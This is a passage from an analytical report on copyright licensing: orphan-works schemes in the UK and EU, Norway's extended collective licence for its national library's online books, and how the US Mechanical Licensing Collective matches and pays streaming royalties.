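The cost of searching largely explains why neither scheme led to mass digitisation. The CREATe team concluded that both might suit an institution with a few high-risk works, but not one with a large collection. In the European Commission's survey, two-thirds of respondents found it a problem that the sources they had to check were poor or hard to access. But cost alone doesn't explain why an institution that had already searched would not apply.

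A better explanation is that many institutions can publish orphan works without permission and rarely face consequences. None of the five British institutions that Stobo and colleagues interviewed had used the UK licence or thought they were likely to. The National Library of Scotland found the official requirements for an adequate search unclear and was more comfortable with its own standard. The National Library of Wales had put a large archive about the First World War online after contacting only a small number of rightsholders. Its catalogue lists the rights status of more than 1.1 million entries as unknown. Some of those must be out of copyright, but the total is still far larger than the 828 works that the UK licensed.

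When rightsholders complain, they usually want the work taken down. The Welsh library and the film institute could each recall one or two such requests at most, while the British Library had received "scores" over the years. Interviewees mentioned threats of legal action in only two cases, and neither ended in compensation. Museum directors told the government that a rightsholder later emerges in about 1% of cases where a diligent search has failed. If each of those cases cost a museum £200 to sort out, the expected cost of using a work without a licence would be £2, less than the £2.77 minimum for an application and licence for non-commercial use.

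Some institutions don't feel free to take that risk. The National Records of Scotland told the interviewers that "one arm of government can't really disregard laws passed by another", and said it would use the licence if it ever needed to. The British Library liked the certainty of the licence, since any problem would then be the government's. Others avoid digitising orphan works. The scheme had few natural customers because few institutions were both too cautious to publish without permission and willing to pay for long searches.

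A legal route may even reduce what goes online. The interviewee from the Welsh library thought its project would have been much smaller after the 2014 reforms, because the library would have kept mainly to works that were out of copyright or belonged to the Crown.

Narrow scope held back the EU exception more than the UK licence. The exception left out standalone photographs and all commercial use. The licence covered every kind of work, and 652 of the 828 works it had covered by 2019 were still images, so it partly filled the gap. But the licence is limited in time and valid only in the UK, while websites are visible worldwide, so the Intellectual Property Office now advises institutions to let only visitors in the UK see the works.

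Commercial demand was always likely to be small. Someone who needs an old photograph for a book can usually choose another, and the Intellectual Property Office's guidance suggests doing so. Prices also put some people off. One applicant wanted to print an image on perhaps ten pieces of clothing, but the smallest licence was for 5,000, which the office eventually cut to 500. Applicants were still varied, and according to the office's *Orphan Works* (2017) they included nine book publishers, five music producers, a shoe manufacturer and a drinks company.

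Demand fell furthest below expectations in the heritage sector. Officials assumed that museums, archives and libraries would be by far the biggest users, yet in the year to August 2020 they made only 12 of the 40 applications, according to the Intellectual Property Office's *Orphan works licensing scheme* (2020). In the consultation before the launch, the National Museum Directors' Council, which represented 39 major museums, had warned the government that it could afford the scheme only if one blanket licence covered many non-commercial works. The office promised to develop such a licence, and cited that promise as a reason not to lower its forecast. But the scheme opened with a limit of 30 works per application, and in 2019 the British Film Institute was still asking for a way to apply in bulk. Part of the shortfall therefore arose because officials had based their forecast on a scheme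 with a blanket licence and then launched one without it.

The expected benefits had already shrunk by then. The Intellectual Property Office's *Orphan Works* (2012) valued the UK scheme at £417 million after costs. By 2014 officials put its net value at roughly zero, largely because they now expected institutions to digitise their archives under the EU exception. Repealing that exception removed the route they had expected most digitisation to take, and left institutions with a licence that hadn't been designed for that purpose.

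### Careful enough for whom?

The government defended the scheme in its 2020 review. It found that both schemes had "operated broadly as intended" and recommended keeping the licence. It acknowledged that the scheme had raised less money than forecast but noted that fewer applications also meant lower running costs. The licence did help some users, including the Hayward Gallery in London, which licensed orphan works for an exhibition that drew 26,000 visits. Some searches also found the rightsholder, so users could deal with them directly. Licence counts don't include this benefit.

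These are fair points, but they are an undemanding test of the scheme. One of the government's stated aims was to make works more widely available, yet many respondents to the review had never used the licence. The evidence was also mostly stakeholders' general impressions, and the office admitted that few of them could put a figure on costs or benefits.

Rightsholders complained that some searches had been careless. The Design and Artists Copyright Society, a collecting society for more than 100,000 visual artists, said that nobody had contacted it as part of a diligent search. BAPLA, the trade body for picture libraries, had received 58 search requests since 2014, although the office had licensed 652 still images. This gap suggests that some searches were careless but doesn't prove it, because one request may cover several pictures and a picture library is unlikely to know who took a family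 snapshot. The office replied that its guidance already listed the relevant places to check and that applicants had to sign a statement of truth.

By August 2020 the office had not refused a single application, which could mean that applicants were careful or that the office was lenient. Between October 2014 and August 2020, 20 people used the register's contact form to claim a work, and the office compensated none of them. Its figures don't show whether these were mistakes, claims without proof or claims on applications that the office had not yet approved. The lack of successful claims doesn't settle whether applicants were careful, because few rightsholders would bother to claim even if the search for them had been poor. A photographer would have to come across the work on the register, then prove both identity and ownership, and would receive 10p for a non-commercial use.

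Users found the searches too burdensome, while artists found them too lax. Both can be right, because a search can take hours in unhelpful databases and still miss the one society that could have identified the photographer.

### Paying for people who never appear

In August 2020 the UK scheme's payout rate was zero. Almost all the money had come from a few commercial users. In the first year, according to the Intellectual Property Office's *Orphan works*, 35 works licensed for commercial use brought in £7,980.77, an average of £228 each, and 212 works licensed for non-commercial use brought in £21.20.

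Under the eight-year rule, unclaimed fees from the earliest licences could start covering the scheme's own costs in late 2022. Officials had expected from the beginning to recover the £267,000 set-up cost and £33,000 a year in running costs from application fees and unclaimed licence fees. In practice, a fee paid on behalf of a missing photographer therefore becomes a second administration charge. The charge is small, because the first ten years of licence fees would cover only about a fifth of the planned set-up cost.

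The EU's approach avoids collecting money that nobody claims. Of the 40 respondents to the Commission's survey who had an answer, 85% said that rightsholders rarely or never ended a work's orphan status. But an institution using an orphan work doesn't know how much it would owe if the rightsholder did, and the Commission found that this may put some institutions off. Institutions in Germany, Lithuania and the UK seem to have made more use of the exception, and the Commission suggested that detailed compensation rules may have helped. Despite the low uptake, the Commission proposed no changes to the law, partly because a newer EU regime for out-of-commerce works overlaps considerably with the orphan-works rules.

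Canada's Copyright Board has used two other methods. Sometimes the user pays only if the rightsholder appears. In other cases the user pays a collecting society that represents similar rightsholders, so the money reaches working authors or artists, though not the ones whose works are being used.

For non-commercial uses, the evidence favours paying only if the rightsholder comes forward, at a rate published beforehand, because paying in advance means spending £50 or more to set aside 10p. Advance payment makes more sense for commercial uses, even when the rightsholder never appears. If orphan photographs were free, publishers would have a reason to prefer them to pictures by living photographers. The British government set its commercial fees near market rates partly to prevent this, and a fee can have that effect regardless of who receives the money.

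## Does licensing on behalf of absent owners work better?

Norway's National Library pays one annual fee to put about 400,000 books online, including books whose owners nobody has looked for. It uses an extended collective licence, which by law also covers rightsholders who never joined the collecting society. Britain's orphan-works scheme, by comparison, licensed 828 works in four and a half years. Extended collective licensing has worked well in the Nordic countries but has been hard to copy. By 2020 nobody had used Britain's version of this licence, and courts in Luxembourg and New York had stopped two schemes built on a similar idea.

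### How the licence is made

The Nordic countries passed the first of these laws in the early 1960s to cover music on the radio. Public broadcasters already had agreements with collecting societies, but they couldn't easily tell which composers had never joined. Legislators didn't think broadcasters should have to pay to find out (Axhamn, 2019). *The present, past and future role of Extended Collective Licenses* (Bergstrøm, 2026), written by an employee of the Norwegian library, describes how the licences work now.

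The society first needs permission from many of the rightsholders whose works the licence would cover, and in Denmark, Finland and Norway it also needs state approval. Once it has agreed the uses and the price with a user, such as a library, the law extends the agreement to non-members. EU law requires publicity before the use begins, but not a letter to each rightsholder. Non-members can withdraw their works at any time. In the Nordic countries, those who stay in can demand individual payment if they show that somebody used their works.

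The system depends heavily on the society's membership, but the laws are vague about how many members are enough. Denmark and Norway ask for a "substantial number" and Finland and Sweden for a majority, but in practice none of the four countries insists on a majority. Regulators also consider whether the society is stable and able to distribute money. Foreign authors count if people in the country use their works, so societies sign agreements with their counterparts abroad.

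The right to withdraw is less well established than the other safeguards. Danish, Finnish and Norwegian law used to guarantee it only for certain uses, and some Nordic scholars considered it unnecessary because non-members could already claim payment. They also worried that one illustrator's withdrawal could take a whole book with many contributors out of the licence. The EU's 2019 copyright directive made the right compulsory. It also limited extended licences to well-defined uses that would probably not happen if users had to obtain each permission separately.

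### Norway's Bookshelf

The library's service, called Bokhylla ("bookshelf"), began in 2009 under an agreement with Kopinor, the Norwegian collecting society for printed works. The library was already scanning its entire collection to preserve it, so it needed only the right to show the scans. In January 2014, AFP (2014) reported that 135,000 works were online out of a planned 250,000, all published before 2001. A new agreement in October 2023 added books published up to 2005, bringing the total to about 400,000.

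At first the library paid by the page. The AFP report, as published in the Pakistani newspaper Dawn, gives the 2013 rate as 0.36 kroner (about four euro cents), due to fall to 0.33 kroner in 2015. At the 2013 rate, a 200-page book cost the library 72 kroner a year, whether it was a thriller or an old regional almanac. The library now pays an inflation-linked lump sum under Kopinor's *Bookshelf agreement*, set at 24.5 million kroner for 2024. That is about 61 kroner (roughly €5) a book and about 3% of the library's 2023 budget.

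Whether the Norwegian licence is cheap depends on the alternative. According to Bergstrøm, the European Commission thought in 2011 that Norway's fees were excessive for dealing with orphan works. The British Library's test found that clearing a book took four hours, so clearing 400,000 books individually would take 1.6 million hours. At the £14.01 an hour that British officials used for archivists' time, this would cost about £22 million, or roughly 12 years of Norwegian licence fees. Norway's national library pays the fee every year but would pay for the searches only once, so searching might cost less in the long run. But the British Library obtained permission for only 17% of the books it asked about in its test, while the Norwegian licence covers every book except those that rightsholders withdraw.

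Few rightsholders have withdrawn books from Bokhylla. By January 2014 they had removed 3,500, or 1.4% of the planned total. Most were schoolbooks and children's books, which are profitable for publishers, while nearly all the eligible novels by authors such as Stephen King and Jo Nesbø stayed. Objecting is easy because an author or publisher only has to contact a named member of staff, according to Kopinor's notice to rightsholders, *Ny Bokhylla-avtale 2024*. Earlier withdrawals carry over to the new agreement, though anyone who wants to remove a book from 2001–2005 must ask again.

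The terms also give rightsholders little reason to leave. The service is open only to internet users in Norway and to people abroad whom the library grants access, mainly for research and teaching. Readers can't download or print the books, and outside search engines can't index the text. The library may not use the books to train AI unless the parties specifically agree or its existing legal powers allow it. In 2014 sales did not appear to have suffered, although this was an impression, not a study's finding. Readers had opened 85% of the books at least once. By 2023 the whole online library, which also includes newspapers and out-of-copyright books, had more than 20,000 users a day, according to the library's annual report, Nasjonalbiblioteket's *Årsrapport 2023* (2024).

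The agreement also protects the library from legal claims. If an author who never joined Kopinor demands compensation, the library must reject the claim and refer the author to Kopinor, which pays. The library and Kopinor split the cost equally only when the claim concerns readers abroad. British institutions could get similar protection from the orphan-works licence, but only after searching for each work's owner.

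An annual fee is risky because the money can run out. In April 2023 the library told its advisory council that a budget cut of more than 20 million kroner would end access to about 100,000 books, according to the minutes (Nasjonalbiblioteket, 2023). The new agreement replaced that plan, but either party can end it at the close of any year with three months' notice, and the library would then have to take the books down. Finland's National Gallery avoided this risk in 2014 by paying the artists' and photographers' societies a lump sum for the remaining copyright term of the works in its collection. It now pays only for new acquisitions.

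### Who gets the Norwegian money

Creators receive about 76% of the Bookshelf money for books published up to 2000 and publishers 24%, according to Kopinor's *Fordelingsgrunnlag* (2026). For books from 2001 to 2005 the split is 70 to 30. Arbitrators set the split for the older group in 2020, after publishers had asked for half. They sided with the authors because the books were old and many had not come from a commercial publisher, according to *Fordeling av kollektivt vederlag* (Levin, Smith-Meyer and Wøllo, 2024), a handbook for Kopinor's members. Norwegian authors therefore have a guaranteed share that doesn't depend on their publishing contracts.

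For money collected since 2022, Kopinor pays writers and publishers individually where it has the data. It pays illustrators, photographers and translators through their organisations, because it doesn't have records of who contributed to which book. It estimates their shares from a sample survey of the books on the site.

Non-members have the same right to payment, but Kopinor has to find them first. If it can't, it holds the money for three years after collecting it, then divides it among its 23 member organisations in proportion to what they received the previous year. These organisations may spend the money on grants, courses or direct payments, so an untraced writer's fee may help fund another writer's grant. The organisations that run Kopinor therefore gain a little whenever it fails to find someone, although paying writers individually makes this less common.

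Some authors may go unpaid even though Kopinor knows who they are. It makes no individual payment below 250 kroner, a minimum that used to be 800. It records smaller sums until they add up to the minimum, but any money not paid within three years lapses. An author with one average book on the site earns at most 47 kroner a year, or about 140 kroner in three years, so she may never receive any of it unless Kopinor also owes her money from another source.

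The Bookshelf is more precise than most of what Kopinor does. Kopinor's *Årsmelding 2024* reports income of 485.6 million kroner in 2024 and collective payments of 297.6 million to its member organisations. Kopinor bases the organisations' shares on statistics and negotiation because it usually doesn't know which works people copied.

### Google Books, France and Britain

Google tried to get similar rights by settling a lawsuit. It began scanning library books in 2004, and authors and publishers sued the following year. The two sides proposed a settlement that would have bound every rightsholder in the class who didn't opt out, so a court order would have done what legislation does in Norway. Google would have contributed $34.5 million to set up a Book Rights Registry, sold access to out-of-print books and passed 63% of the revenue to the registry, which would have looked for the owners and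 paid them.

The first version of the Google Books settlement let the registry spend unclaimed money on its own costs and share the rest among owners who had registered. After objections, the parties agreed to hold the money for ten years, spend up to a quarter of it on finding owners and eventually give the remainder to literacy charities. Judge Denny Chin refused to approve the settlement in March 2011. The lawsuit was about scanning books and showing short extracts, but the settlement would have let Google sell whole books in future. It would also have given Google rights over orphan works that its competitors couldn't get. Chin thought that Congress should decide what happens to orphan works. About 6,800 owners had opted out of the settlement, and he thought many of the objections would disappear if owners had to opt in instead. In 2015 an appeals court held that the scanning and the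 extracts were fair use, so Google didn't need a licence for them.

France passed a law in 2012, and from 2013 its national library listed French books published before 2001 that were no longer on sale. Authors had six months to object, after which a collecting society could license digital editions. An author who wanted to withdraw later needed the publisher's agreement or proof of being the sole owner of the digital rights. Two writers, Marc Soulier and Sara Doke, challenged the scheme, and in November 2016 the EU's Court of Justice found that it conflicted with EU copyright law. The judges accepted that an author's silence could count as consent, but only if the author had actually been informed of the planned use and how to stop it. The French law did not provide for informing authors individually. The judges also objected to making an author's withdrawal depend on the publisher.

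This threatened extended licences throughout the EU, because a society that could contact every author individually would have little need for one. The 2019 directive largely removed the problem by expressly authorising these licences and accepting general publicity in place of individual notice.

That came too late for the first British application. Britain had created a framework for extended licences in 2014, and the Copyright Licensing Agency, which licenses copying from books and magazines, applied to use it. The government consulted the public through the Intellectual Property Office's *Extended Collective Licensing (ECL)* (2017), but the agency later withdrew. In its 2020 review, the Intellectual Property Office attributed the withdrawal mainly to the Soulier and Doke ruling. The agency and its member societies had spent more than £100,000, mostly on staff and advertising, whereas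 officials had expected the whole policy to cost about £90,000.

The British framework might have fared better in court than the French one, because it required a representative society and let non-members opt out, but nobody tested this. The government kept the framework and updated its guidance for applicants, *Extended Collective Licensing (ECL)*, in January 2025. It is unclear whether any society has obtained an authorisation since the review.

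### The EU's rules for out-of-commerce works

Articles 8 to 11 of the 2019 directive apply the idea to works that are no longer on sale, whether or not anyone knows who owns them. A library, archive or museum makes a reasonable effort to check that a work is unavailable, which is much easier than a diligent search for its owner. If a representative collecting society exists, the institution needs a licence from it, and that licence also covers non-members. If there is no such society, the institution may publish the work on a non-commercial website without paying. In both cases it must first register the work on an EU portal and wait six months, and rightsholders can withdraw at any time.

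Institutions have registered 2.7 million works under the out-of-commerce regime, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Out-of-commerce regime does not solve access to 20th century heritage*, compared with 18,649 in the EU's orphan-works database in June 2020. Only 394 rightsholders have withdrawn works, about one rightsholder for every 7,000 works registered, and another six have withdrawn everything they own. Licences cost about €1.2 million a year in total across the three countries that use the regime most.

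Slovakia (40%), the Netherlands (27%) and Czechia (25%) account for 92% of the registrations. Eleven of the 27 member states have registered nothing. About a third of all registrations rely on the free exception, and Dutch institutions made more than three-quarters of those. Most Dutch registrations therefore rely on the exception, while Slovakia and Czechia must account for most of the licensed works.

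Elsewhere, negotiations often fail because the collecting society would gain little from a small licence and loses nothing by refusing one. Even if it refuses, its existence stops the institution from using the copyright exception. In Sweden a society has refused outright. Others have proposed terms that institutions couldn't meet, and some talks have lasted four years, which only a large institution can sustain. A single book may also require agreements with separate societies for its text and its pictures. The directive requires governments to organise talks between the two sides, but most haven't.

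Wolters Kluwer's analysis draws on a network of heritage institutions, which want cheaper access, and its verdict that the regime has failed is too harsh given how many works have been registered. But its diagnosis is convincing. The analysis proposes requiring societies to publish suitable licence terms in advance, and letting institutions use the exception where a society hasn't done so. A society that refused to deal would then lose the fee, so it would have a reason to negotiate.

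### When a collective deal is possible

Bergstrøm attributes the Nordic successes to political will, public money, representative societies and long relationships between the parties. Some Nordic scholars have doubted that the system would work outside small countries where people trust each other and are used to collective bargaining. Experience in Slovakia and Czechia suggests that it can, so Nordic culture doesn't seem essential. A collecting society still has to want the deal, and rightsholders have to trust the society enough to stay in.

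Having one known user also helps. The AFP report in Dawn attributed Norway's progress partly to the small number of parties, since only the library and Kopinor had to agree. A single public library is easy to hold to its promises, because if it allowed downloads, Kopinor would know whom to complain to and could end the agreement. A society licensing an entire industry would have to set terms for companies it did not know and check what they did.

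It is easier to agree on a price when a licence covers only one sector. For books, Kopinor and the library could start with a rate per page, without deciding how much a photograph is worth compared with a song. Even so, authors and publishers needed arbitrators to divide the money. The price can stay low because most old books earn little, and owners who think theirs are worth more can remove them.

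Some AI licences already follow this pattern. Kopinor has agreed a paid licence, separate from the Bookshelf, that lets the National Library use newspaper articles more than a year old to develop Norwegian and Sami language models. That licence covers one user and one kind of work. *First extended collective licence approval for text and data mining* (Foged, 2026) reports that Denmark approved its first extended licence for data mining and AI use on 8 December 2025. Spain had withdrawn its broader draft 11 months earlier. Denmark has the same data-mining exception as Spain, so developers in both countries need a licence only for works whose rightsholders have opted out.

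## How do statutory licences find and pay the owners?

Owners can't withdraw from a statutory licence as they can from Norway's and Denmark's extended licences, so users never have to ask permission. The body that collects the fee still has to find the owners to pay them. The American licence for streaming songs is a good test of how well this works because its administrator publishes detailed figures. By March 2026, about 85% of the money it had collected for songs streamed between 2021 and 2024 had reached an owner.

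A non-profit called the Mechanical Licensing Collective (MLC) runs the licence. Congress provided for it in the *Orrin G. Hatch–Bob Goodlatte Music Modernization Act* (2018), after complaints about the old rules. *Senate Report 115-339* summarises those complaints, which were that the rules were too difficult to comply with and rewarded creators poorly. The MLC began collecting royalties in January 2021. A "mechanical" royalty is payment for copying a song, and the term dates from the player-piano era. A song and a recording of it have separate copyrights, often with different owners, and the MLC pays only for the song.

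### From a play to a payment

Suppose somebody in Ohio plays a track on Spotify in February 2026.

1. Spotify works out what it owes for the month. The main rate for 2026 is 15.3% of revenue, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Here’s exactly what Amazon, Spotify, Apple and other streaming services want to* (2026). Spotify subtracts what it pays separately for the right to perform songs, and the rest is the mechanical royalty. Other formulas, such as a minimum per subscriber, can raise the total.
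2. It sends the MLC the money, with a usage report listing the recordings that people played.
3. The MLC tries to match each recording to a song in its public database, which holds more than 54 million songs.
4. If it finds the song, it pays whoever has registered a share. This is often a publisher, which then pays the songwriter under their contract. Songwriters who have kept their rights can join the MLC and receive the money themselves.

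The payment for February arrived on 14 May. The MLC's *May 2026 Royalty Distribution Recap* (2026) puts the total reported by services at $77.1 million, of which $1.5 million covered songs they had licensed directly from the owners. The MLC collected the other $75.7 million and paid out $56.5 million, or 75%. It couldn't match $12.9 million to any song. Another $5.2 million was for unclaimed shares of songs it had matched, and $1.1 million was in dispute.

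Every month the MLC also rechecks unpaid royalties from earlier periods against its database, because members keep adding songs. In May this released another $7.6 million. The table, calculated from the MLC's *Annual Report 2025*, shows how much these repeated checks have raised the payout rate and the match rate (the share of royalties the MLC can connect to a song).

| Year of use | Match rate, first attempt | Match rate, March 2026 | Payout rate, March of the following year | Payout rate, March 2026 |
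|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 83.1% | 93.9% | 73% | 84% |
| 2022 | 84.9% | 93.4% | 77% | 86% |
| 2023 | 85.3% | 92.9% | 77% | 85% |
| 2024 | 84.3% | 91.4% | 80% | 84% |

The MLC's usual headline figure is its match rate, which at about 92% overall is higher than its payout rate. But a match only identifies the song. The payout rate for 2021 is no higher after five years than the rate for 2024 after little more than one, so time alone may not get much of the remaining 15% paid out. The MLC has also reported that each round of matching now adds less than the one before.

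The MLC was still holding $614.9 million in February 2026, according to its *2025 Annual Royalty Recap*. That included $328.2 million in unmatched royalties, $260.5 million for unclaimed shares of known songs, and $26.2 million on hold, mostly for legal reasons such as ownership disputes.

### Why the money gets stuck

Labels and distributors supply recordings and information about them to streaming services, while publishers and songwriters register the songs. Recordings and songs have separate standard codes, but the U.S. Code's *Title 17—Copyrights § 115* requires the MLC to list these codes only where they are reasonably available. Without the codes, matching depends on titles and names, and many songs have similar titles.

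A match can also be wrong. AIMi Labs, which is developing a tool for checking music rights, examined the MLC's records for 111 tracks on ten of the best-selling albums ever made. It found that 56 of the tracks were linked to more than one song record, according to Hypebot's *Even the Biggest Songs in History Have Metadata Problems* (2026). Some of these links were legitimate, since a remix can involve a second song. But Fleetwood Mac's "Don't Stop" was linked to Queen's "Don't Stop Me Now" and Journey's "Don't Stop Believin'" as well as to the right song. The public data doesn't show whether any money went to the wrong people, but any such payments would still count towards both the match rate and the payout rate.

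Shared ownership can leave money unpaid even when the MLC knows which song people played. If a song with three writers earns $1,000, and two of them register shares of 35% each while the third never registers, the MLC pays out $700 and holds $300. Sometimes the registered shares add up to more than 100%, and the MLC then holds money until the claimants resolve the dispute.

Better software can help match royalties to songs, but owners must claim their shares themselves. By March 2026, the unmatched money for usage in 2021–2024 had fallen 39% from the amounts first reported in each year's accounts, while the unclaimed money had fallen 28%. Some owners probably don't know they have anything to claim. A musician who uploads a home recording through a distributor may supply all the details of the recording without realising that the song must be registered separately.

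Searching for owners who haven't registered can be worthwhile. In 2025 the MLC searched its records for non-members who were owed money. It signed up more than 220 of them and paid them nearly $4 million, an average of about $18,000 each. It also gave more than 120 distributors data on 6.6 million unmatched recordings so they could alert their customers.

The U.S. Copyright Office (2026) renewed the MLC's appointment in June after a review that began in January 2024. It called the licence "a great success" for publishers, songwriters and streaming services, according to Music Business Worldwide's *US Register of Copyrights continues The MLC’s designation*. It also asked the MLC to improve its database tools and disclose more about its match rates and investments.

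### The money from before 2021

The MLC also inherited a backlog of unmatched royalties. Until 2021 streaming services looked for song owners themselves, and they kept the royalties of owners they couldn't find. Twenty services handed over $424.4 million that year in return for protection from liability for past infringement, according to Music Ally's *MLC reveals $424.4m of unmatched US streaming royalties*. The total later rose to about $427 million from 21 services, then fell to $397 million after a tribunal settled the final rates for 2018–2020.

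By June 2026 the MLC had paid out $236.6 million of this, or 59.6%. The MLC's *May 2026 Historical Royalties Update* (2026) gives the share paid for each period: over 97% for 2008–2012, though that was less than half a million dollars in total, about 56% for 2013–2017, and nearly 60% for 2018–2020, when most of the backlog arose. In May 2026 the MLC paid out another $1.9 million. At that pace the remaining $161 million would take about seven years to pay out, and the pace will probably slow.

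The 59.6% is lower than the 85% for recent years, but these were the hardest cases. As the MLC pointed out in *MLC Ex Parte Meeting Summary* (2025), the law let services hand over only royalties whose owners they had failed to find after good-faith efforts. The MLC could still pay well over half of the money, which suggests that a shared database and a public search for owners work much better than 21 companies searching separately. By early 2026, however, the MLC had matched about $317 million of the backlog to songs but paid only $229 million, leaving some $88 million it couldn't pay even though it knew the songs.

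### Who should get what nobody claims?

After at least three years, the MLC must share unmatched and unclaimed royalties among the owners it has found, in proportion to their market share. It intends to start in April 2027 with the royalties for January 2021, and then to distribute one month's worth each month. According to its *Market Share Distributions*, the MLC will divide the money song by song within each streaming service and add interest.

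Suppose a service's subscribers generated $1 million in song royalties in one month, and the MLC paid out $900,000 but could not match the other $100,000 to an owner. Sharing the $100,000 in proportion to the earlier payments would increase each one by a ninth. A song that had earned $9,000 would receive another $1,000, and one that had earned $9 would receive another $1. A songwriter who had never registered would receive nothing. Publishers must pass at least half of this extra money to their own songwriters.

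Critics object that distributing unclaimed money by market share takes it from small owners and gives it to large ones. The Trichordist, a blog that campaigns for artists' rights, argued that most of the money belongs to independent songwriters, many of whom don't know about the scheme. Houghton (2026), in *ARTISTS*, warned that major publishers would be the main winners. These publishers have the staff to register every song properly, so the missing owners are probably mostly smaller. If the MLC distributed all $589 million of its unmatched and unclaimed money today, a publisher with a quarter of the market would receive about $147 million.

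Houghton's figures are misleading, though. The MLC's first distribution will be less than $7 million, whereas according to the article it will start handing out $424 million in April 2027. The $424 million is the older backlog, much of which has already reached its owners and the rest of which will be paid later.

The MLC's board also has a conflict of interest. Publishers hold ten of its 14 voting seats, and in June 2026 their representatives included executives from Sony, Universal and Warner Chappell. These companies gain when royalties go unclaimed. The law tries to limit the problem by giving songwriters half the seats on a committee that oversees unclaimed royalties. Publishers also have a reason to want good matching, because some of the unmatched songs are their own.

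The MLC's main defence is that further searching isn't worth the effort. It reported in 2026 that fewer than 5% of unmatched recordings had earned more than $1, and that the rest had earned an average of five or six cents each. It added that Congress never meant it to keep the money indefinitely, and that owners of songs streamed in 2021 will have had about six years to come forward, twice the legal minimum.

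But those averages are taken across recordings, so they don't show where most of the money is. Even if there were a billion unmatched recordings, the ones worth a few cents would account for only about $57 million of the $328 million. Most of the unmatched money must belong to the small minority of recordings that earned more than $1, and some of their owners may be worth finding. The figures also leave out unclaimed shares, where the MLC already knows the song. It would make sense to distribute the tiny sums by market share now and keep looking for the owners of the larger ones.

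In a 2021 study, the Copyright Office advised the MLC to wait at least five years before the first distribution. Three songwriters' organisations welcomed this advice in Music Creators of North America's *US music creator organizations SGA, SCL and MCNA applaud Copyright Office* (2021), but warned that there was "a long way to go" in identifying the right recipients. The planned date follows the Office's advice. As it approaches, BMI, which collects performance royalties for songwriters, has been urging self-published writers to check their records in *Review Your Songs Today To See if You’re Eligible for Royalties* (2026).

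### Paying performers directly

The MLC's payments often go through a publisher, and how much the songwriter receives depends on a private contract. SoundExchange, which collects American royalties for recordings, pays performers directly. Its main licence covers internet and satellite radio, where listeners can't choose each track. The law gives 50% of the money to the owner of the recording, usually a label, 45% to the featured artist and 5% to funds for backing musicians and singers. A label can't use the artist's 45% to recover an advance, because it never handles that money.

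Norwegian authors have a similar guarantee for their share of the Bookshelf fee. SoundExchange's task is also simpler than the MLC's, since the artist's name is normally on the recording and the label's share rarely has several owners, but it still has to find performers who haven't registered. Direct payment doesn't extend to on-demand services such as Spotify, which negotiate with labels, so performers' earnings there depend on their record contracts.

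American performers also earn royalties abroad, and these depend on foreign law. In July 2026 music organisations asked the US government to oppose an EU proposal that they thought would cost American artists nearly $300 million a year, according to SoundExchange's *Music Industry Organizations Urge USTR to Oppose EU Proposal* (2026).

### Dividing a pool between film, sport and music

Everyone the MLC pays owns songs, so the number of plays is a reasonable guide to what each is due. Cable television has no common unit like this. Since 1978 American cable companies have paid a statutory fee to carry television stations from other areas, and satellite companies have paid a similar one since the late 1980s. A cable company in Iowa that carried a Chicago station might show its subscribers a baseball game, an old film, the local news and a church service in one day, all with music in them, but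 it paid the Copyright Office one sum for everything.

The claimants form groups, including film and syndicated television companies, sports leagues, commercial broadcasters, public broadcasters, religious broadcasters and music societies. If they can't agree on shares, a panel of three government judges, now the Copyright Royalty Board, decides what each type of programme would have been worth in an open market. No such market exists, so each group hires economists to estimate these values. Film companies have relied on viewing figures, which favour programmes that fill many hours. Sports leagues have relied on surveys that ask cable executives how they would divide a fixed budget, because executives pay far more for live sport than its airtime would suggest.

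In the case on the 2010–2013 cable fees, the judges gave most weight to statistical models that compared what cable companies paid with the mix of programmes on the stations they carried. They published the final division in February 2019, more than eight years after the first payments. The groups didn't have to wait for all of the money, because the judges can release undisputed amounts early. The rest earns interest. Each group's members must then divide its share among themselves, which can lead to more hearings.

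When Congress put a charge on digital audio recorders, it avoided arguments over how to divide the money by fixing the split in law. Under *17 USC 1006*, two-thirds goes to a fund for recordings and the rest to a fund for songs. A fixed split costs almost nothing to apply, and each group knows its share in advance, but only Congress can change it if the market shifts. That matters less for two closely related kinds of owner than it would for owners as different as film companies, baseball teams and churches.

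### Who sets the rate, and who pays for the hearing

The Copyright Royalty Board also sets the price of songs, usually for five years at a time. Publishers and streaming services first try to settle. If they fail, the judges hear evidence and try to find the rate that a willing buyer and seller would have agreed on. In *Identifying an "Effectively Competitive" Market* (in *Past, Present and Future of Copyright Licensing*, 2025), Judge David Strickler describes this as the board's work.

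The two sides' opening proposals are usually far apart. For 2028–2032, publishers and songwriters want services to pay the greatest of four amounts, one of which is 20% of revenue. Spotify, Apple, Google and Pandora want to keep the 2027 rate of 15.35%, while Amazon wants 13.4%. For the current period, Spotify and Pandora first offered 10.5% against a request for 20%, and the parties settled after about ten months at 15.1%, rising to 15.35%.

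Settlements matter because a contested case can last longer than the period it covers. The rates for 2018–2022 became final only in August 2023, after an appeal sent the case back to the judges. The MLC therefore couldn't begin paying the backlog for 2018–2020 until April 2024. It had been using the previous period's rates for songs streamed in 2021 and 2022, and in late 2025 it expected to keep processing corrections, some for 2021, into spring 2026. The judges have been closer to schedule with recordings on internet radio. The Copyright Royalty Board's *Determination of Rates and Terms for Digital Performance of Sound Recordings* (2026) came out in March for a period that had started that January.

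Taxpayers largely fund the judges, and each party pays its own lawyers and economists. Before 2005, private arbitrators did the judges' work, and the parties paid them too. Filing a petition to take part now costs $150, but an individual can hardly afford the experts that Apple or the publishers' association can. The songwriter George Johnson nevertheless represented himself throughout the case over the 2018–2022 rates.

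Streaming services pay the MLC's reasonable running costs through a separate charge, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Periodic Review of the Designations of the Mechanical Licensing Collective* (2024). Unlike most collecting societies, the MLC therefore doesn't have to deduct these costs from royalties. DIMA's *U.S. Copyright Office’s Redesignation of the MLC and DLC* (2026) puts the services' total bill so far at a quarter of a billion dollars.

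Even after the judges set a rate, the parties can dispute which rate applies. When Spotify added audiobooks to its Premium subscriptions, it reclassified the subscriptions as bundles, for which the minimum royalty is 33 cents per subscriber instead of 60. The MLC sued in May 2024. A court dismissed the original claims in January 2025 but later let the MLC amend them, and the case was still pending in mid-2026.

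## What do levies on copying devices show?

The MLC is holding hundreds of millions of dollars because it can't match every song to an owner who has claimed it. A levy on copying devices avoids that problem because it is charged without any record of which songs or films people copy at home. Levies raise more than €1 billion a year worldwide, according to *Private Copying Global Study 2026* (2026), by CISAC, an international confederation of authors' societies, and three partners. But without knowing what people copied, it is hard to say what the copying is worth, and rightsholders and device makers have argued about that for decades.

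### How the levy works

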